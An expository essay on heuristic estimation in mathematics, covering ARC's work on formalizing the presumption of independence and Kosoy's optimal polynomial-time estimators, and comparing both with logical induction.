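Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start with how mathematicians estimate the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is extremely hard to calculate, so mathematicians multiply the two separate probabilities and expect about N/(ln N)<sup>2</sup> pairs. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Together, all the known corrections of this kind raise the estimate by about 30%.

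The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until somebody notices that one number in each pair is even. An estimate of this kind can therefore give a claim probability 1 and still be wrong, because the probability allows for bad luck but not for the chance that everyone has overlooked an argument.

For example, let x, y and z be independent fair bits. The chance that x and y are both 1 is 1/4, and the chance that x or z is 1 is 3/4. If we presume that these two statements are independent, the chance that both hold is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. But if x and y are both 1, then x is 1, so "x or z" also holds. Taking this argument into account raises the estimate to 1/4, the chance of "x and y" alone. This is the exact probability, since two of the eight equally likely combinations, 110 and 111, make both statements true.

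A heuristic estimator is a program that would do this in general. It takes a quantity Y and a set Π of arguments and returns a best guess, written G(Y | Π). Like a proof checker, it relies on someone else to find the arguments. But a proof checker establishes nothing until it receives a valid proof, while an estimator always gives a number and has to combine arguments that support different estimates.

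Christiano and colleagues work through such a series of arguments by hand for Fermat's last theorem. The table gives the estimated chance that some positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>4</sup> + b<sup>4</sup> = c<sup>4</sup>, as they add each argument to the earlier ones.

| Argument added | Estimated chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| None beyond the presumption of independence | 2.8% |
| There is no solution in which the larger of a and b is 6 | 2.3% |
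| Multiplying a solution by any number gives another solution | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are commoner at the low end of each range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

For cubes the change is much larger. The basic estimate makes a solution almost certain. But every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula, and no small solution exists, so the chance drops to 0.

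One of these stages of belief is later than another if it includes all the same arguments and at least one more, so ordering them requires no clock or day number. If one person has only the argument about multiples and another has only the argument about remainders, neither person's stage is later than the other's. If they pool their arguments, they reach a stage later than both.

### Six requirements that no known estimator met

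Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- It estimates a constant, such as 7, correctly.
- Its estimate for a sum is the sum of its estimates for the parts, and likewise for multiples. This property is called linearity.
- It respects proofs, so that once it has a proof that a quantity is at least zero, no further argument makes its estimate negative.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
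- Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate for their product is the product of its estimates.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. Respect for proofs and linearity are each easy to satisfy alone but hard to combine with the rest. Suppose an estimator always picks the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Let A and B be bits so complicated that nobody can prove anything about them. For each of the four possible combinations of A and B, let a quantity be 1 if that combination is the true one and 0 otherwise. The only proven bounds on each quantity are 0 and 1, so the estimator estimates each at 1/2. The four estimates add up to 2, although the quantities themselves add up to 1 because exactly one combination is true.

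A better method, cumulant propagation, goes through a calculation step by step, tracking the average of each intermediate value and some of the correlations among them. It treats every correlation that it does not track as zero. This method has all the listed properties except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the covariance of X with Y and that of Y with Z are both 0.9. If the method does not track the covariance of X with Z, its estimate is

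$$E\bigl[(X - 2Y + Z)^2\bigr] = 1 + 4 + 1 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2(0) = -1.2,$$

although a square can't be negative. Raising the answer to zero would break linearity, since the parts would still add up to −1.2. In this case there is a good repair, which is to guess 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance and get 0.42. For relations among more variables at once, Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair that a computer could carry out in reasonable time.

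Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), achieves both linearity and respect for proofs for logical circuits. It writes the two properties as a list of constraints and solves for estimates that satisfy them all. But the estimates change when someone adds an argument that contains no useful information.

The list deliberately leaves out the property that new arguments always improve an estimate. Christiano and colleagues think no estimator could have this property. For example, suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. If A is 1 and the others are −1, the true sum is −1. A proof that A is 1 then moves the estimate to 1, further from the truth.

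Someone who selects the arguments can therefore mislead an estimator, just as a selection of true theorems can mislead a reasoner who updates a fixed distribution. Hearing from both sides does not solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider a sum of the form

$$\sum_{x=1}^{\infty} \frac{f(x)}{x^{2/3}},$$

where each f(x) behaves like a random draw that is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. Such a sum almost surely has a finite value. Two debaters take turns to calculate one term each, one always choosing a positive term and the other a negative one. The positive terms are rarer but larger, so the estimate grows without limit. Christiano and colleagues conclude that a robust estimate would have to take into account how somebody chose the arguments, which their definition leaves out.

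### Estimating a later estimate

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. With no arguments, each of the 20 digits has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. With all 20 digits proved, the estimate is the true sum, 78.

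Before seeing any of these proofs, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90. In general, if Π′ is a part of the set of arguments Π, then

$$G\bigl(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\bigr) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

This closely matches a property of logical inductors, whose present price for a sentence approaches their expectation of its price on a later day. Here, the larger set of arguments replaces the later day. The property has been proved for logical inductors, but here it is a requirement on a program that nobody has yet found.

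The requirement is also hard to use. An estimator could satisfy it by recognizing questions about its own output and treating them as a special case, so satisfying it doesn't show that the estimator's other estimates are sensible. And since every instance of the equation involves the estimator's own code, the equation is little help to someone who hasn't written that code yet.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with an average over many quantities Y of the same kind. For a simple predictor X, they required that

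$$E\bigl[(Y - G(Y \mid \Pi)) \cdot X\bigr] = 0,$$

so that adding a multiple of X to the estimate could not improve it on average. This led to two difficulties. In one fairly simple problem, finding the right weighted average of two estimates is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a large logical puzzle. The other concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, one chooses one number from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all possible choices. Three natural estimates of the permanent use the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. The weighted sum of these that meets the requirement can be negative even if the table has no negative entries. For a 3 × 3 table with a single 1 and eight 0s, it is about −0.0025.

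Averaging also requires choosing a distribution over quantities, a choice Christiano and colleagues considered arbitrary. They did not find a version of the requirement that satisfied them.

### Estimates without induction

ARC distinguishes its estimators sharply from logical inductors. A logical inductor learns by induction, giving more influence over its prices to methods that have predicted well. According to the 2022 paper, it would not automatically raise its price for the twin prime conjecture when given the argument about 1/ln N. It would give weight to such arguments only after many of them had succeeded.

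The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference with a function that is 1 if a number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the function's average over all numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion. Suppose someone tests 1,000 of them and finds that the function is 1 for 540 and −1 for 460, so the values sum to 80. Sampling assumes that the untested numbers resemble the tested ones, so it gives an average of 80/1,000, or 0.08. An estimator of ARC's kind presumes that the values are unrelated and average zero, so the tests don't change its estimate of zero for each untested number. Its estimate of the overall average is 80/2<sup>30</sup>, less than one ten-millionth.

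The overview says that the lack of correlation would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Strictly, the hypothesis implies only that the total for the first N numbers grows at most slightly faster than the square root of N, much as it would for random signs. At that rate, the average would be far below 0.08.

ARC's recent work centres on the matching sampling principle. It says that for any type of computation and any desired precision, there should be an estimator that works from the computation's structure and does at least as well as random sampling, on average over random instances. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents this as a conjecture. ARC's main success so far is with simple layered neural networks with random weights. Its algorithm estimates a network's average output with the same average error as sampling but less computation. The algorithm uses cumulant propagation,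 the method that gave a negative estimate for a square, so a method that fails on specially chosen cases can still do well on typical ones.

A trained network is not a random instance, and an estimator for it would need arguments that describe its structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says in its overview that it does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type. The results therefore support the presumption of independence as a starting guess, but they do not yet show how arguments should change that guess. A method for doing so would have to replace logical induction's notion of time.

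### The best estimate for a given amount of computing

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with an example in which a car passes with the number 7614829 on its licence plate, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. The natural logarithm of the number is about 15.8, so a random number of this size is prime with a probability of about 6.3%. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the probability by 2, 3/2 and 5/4 and gives about 24%. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) The bet is worth taking if the probability is above 1/11, or about 9%, so it was a good bet on this estimate, even though it loses because the number is 271 × 28,099.

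A calculation of known length settles this bet, but a bet that no odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) might never be settled. Kosoy finds it much less clear that such a sentence has a meaningful probability. The theory therefore covers classes of questions that each have a definite numerical answer, and not the sentences of formal logic.

For each difficulty level k, let D<sub>k</sub> be a probability distribution over questions. For example, D<sub>k</sub> might pick a random number x with k digits and ask whether it has an even number of prime factors. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P, running in time polynomial in k, is optimal if for every rival Q that also runs in polynomial time,

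$$E_{x \sim D_k}\bigl[(P(x) - f(x))^2\bigr] \;\le\; E_{x \sim D_k}\bigl[(Q(x) - f(x))^2\bigr] + \varepsilon(k),$$

where ε(k) shrinks to zero faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k. Other versions of the definition allow a slower rate.

Squared error suits this purpose because it rewards honest probabilities. Suppose that, among questions a program has no time to tell apart, a fraction p have the answer yes. If the program answers q to all of them, its average squared error is

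$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when q equals p. In cryptography, there are bits that, under standard assumptions, no efficient program can guess noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Kosoy proves that for these the constant answer 1/2 is optimal.

### Laws of probability for optimal estimates

The definition implies that no efficient program can predict an optimal estimator's errors. Suppose S is an efficient function with values between −1 and 1, and the average of S times the error f − P is c. Then P + cS is also an efficient estimator, and its squared error is lower by at least c<sup>2</sup>. No efficient estimator can improve on P by more than ε, so the absolute value of c is at most √ε. This is essentially the condition that Christiano and colleagues tried in 2024, but with every efficient function as a predictor. Kosoy avoids their worry about an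 arbitrary distribution by making the distribution part of the problem.

Several laws of probability follow, at least approximately and on average:

- If two answers can't both be yes, the sum of their optimal estimates is an optimal estimate for "one or the other". The errors simply add, so if no efficient function can predict either of them, none can predict the sum.
- Dividing the estimate for "L and M" by the estimate for M gives an optimal estimate for L among the questions where M holds, provided M is not too rare.
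- If learning one answer gives an efficient program no help with another, the product of the estimates is optimal for "both". Kosoy proves this under a precise condition, whereas ARC presumes it by default.
- Among questions with estimates between, say, 30% and 40%, the proportion of yes answers approaches that range, as long as such questions remain a fixed share of the total.

The rule about L and M also applies in some cases where M is false. If it is hard enough for an efficient program to detect that M is false, all optimal estimators still give nearly the same estimate for L given M. Kosoy describes this as a way to ask "what if" questions that are meaningless in ordinary mathematics, where anything follows from a false assumption. No theorem about logical inductors guarantees such agreement when M is false.

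Optimal estimates are also nearly unique. Suppose P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> are both optimal, and let Q be their average. The squared error of Q is the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of the average of (P<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>. Q is also an efficient estimator, so its squared error can't be lower than either of theirs by more than ε, and the average of (P<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup> can be at most 4ε. Q is therefore optimal too, which may not hold for logical inductors, since averaging two of them may not produce another.

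### When an optimal estimator exists

Kosoy proves two general existence theorems. Both use a definition of vanishing error chosen so that a polynomial increase in resources improves an estimator by at most a vanishing amount.

The first theorem covers every problem of this kind, but its estimator can use an extra string of symbols, called advice, for each level of difficulty k. The advice contains the best short program for that level, and its length only needs to grow like the logarithm of k. The advice need not be computable, so the theorem proves that a good estimator exists without providing a way to find it.

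The second theorem needs no advice if an efficient program can generate random questions together with their answers, or at least with unbiased estimates of the answers. Counting prime factors is an example, because known methods can generate large random numbers along with their factors. The estimator generates many solved examples, runs every program up to a certain length on them for a limited time, and picks the one with the lowest total squared error. It then runs that program on the target question. Like a logical inductor, the method learns from experience, but it generates its own practice questions instead of learning from theorems as they are proved.

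Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator, and the favourite example of logical induction is probably one of them. Suppose each level k has a single question, such as whether digit number A(k, k) of pi is a 7, where A is the fast-growing Ackermann function. An estimator that always outputs 10% has a squared error of 0.01 whenever the digit is not a 7. An estimator that always outputs 0 has no error at those levels, so the excess error of the first never vanishes and 10% is not optimal. An estimator that always outputs 1 has no error at the levels where the digit is a 7. An optimal estimator would have to match both constant estimators where they are correct, so its outputs would have to approach the truth at every level, which is impossible if the digits are hard to compute.

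A logical inductor has no such difficulty, because the criterion depends on a trader's gains over many days. A trader who sells the sentence at 10 cents every day wins most of the time but makes no lasting profit. Kosoy's definition compares estimators at each level separately and needs many questions at the same level to average over, whereas a market averages over successive days.

Kosoy's later work with Alexander Appel, infra-Bayesianism, represents beliefs by sets of probability distributions and judges each action by its worst expected result, mainly to deal with worlds that none of a reasoner's hypotheses fully describes. One branch of it includes beliefs about what programs output. Infra-Bayesianism does not replace this theory, though, because its purpose is to guide an agent, not to define the best estimate that a given amount of computing allows.

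### Choosing a budget or a set of arguments

In logical induction, the day number counts the sentences on a list and also limits the traders' computing time. Kosoy separates these roles in a version with two numbers, one for the difficulty of the question and one for the available computing. The second number is easier to explain than a day because it stands for steps that a computer can carry out. But increasing it doesn't describe a reasoner who goes on thinking, because with a larger budget the estimator may select a different program, which need not continue the calculation that the smaller budget allowed. Estimates made with different budgets can be compared, but the definition doesn't place one before the other in time.

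ARC's sets of arguments come closer to a real before and after, since each stage contains the earlier ones and the difference between two stages is a particular piece of reasoning. But nobody has found an estimator that uses them, so there is no proof that such an estimator's estimates would converge, become well calibrated or approach certainty on theorems, as a logical inductor's prices do.

Kosoy's estimators keep more of these guarantees. If the answer to every question in a class is yes, a competing estimator that always answers 1 makes no errors, so an optimal estimator must also approach 1, much as a logical inductor comes to price theorems near $1. But the theory assigns no probability to the consistency of Peano arithmetic or to any other sentence outside a class of questions with computable answers. And since ε(k) only has to approach 0 as k grows, an estimator can still give absurd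 answers on any finite number of levels.

Both kinds of estimator require somebody to make a choice before the agent can respond to the bargain in which Omega asks for $100 because a distant digit of pi is even. With Kosoy's estimators, somebody has to choose the computing budget, because the agent would pay on a small budget and refuse on one large enough to compute the digit. With a heuristic estimator, somebody has to choose the starting set of arguments. The empty set seems natural, and with it the estimator would presumably make the digit equally likely to be odd or even, so the agent would agree to pay. But as Christiano and colleagues point out, an estimator with no arguments need not even estimate 2 × 2 as 4. An agent that always used the empty set to choose its policy might also pay if Omega's request depended on whether 206,892,346 is even. To avoid this, somebody would have to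 decide which arguments are obvious enough to include from the start.
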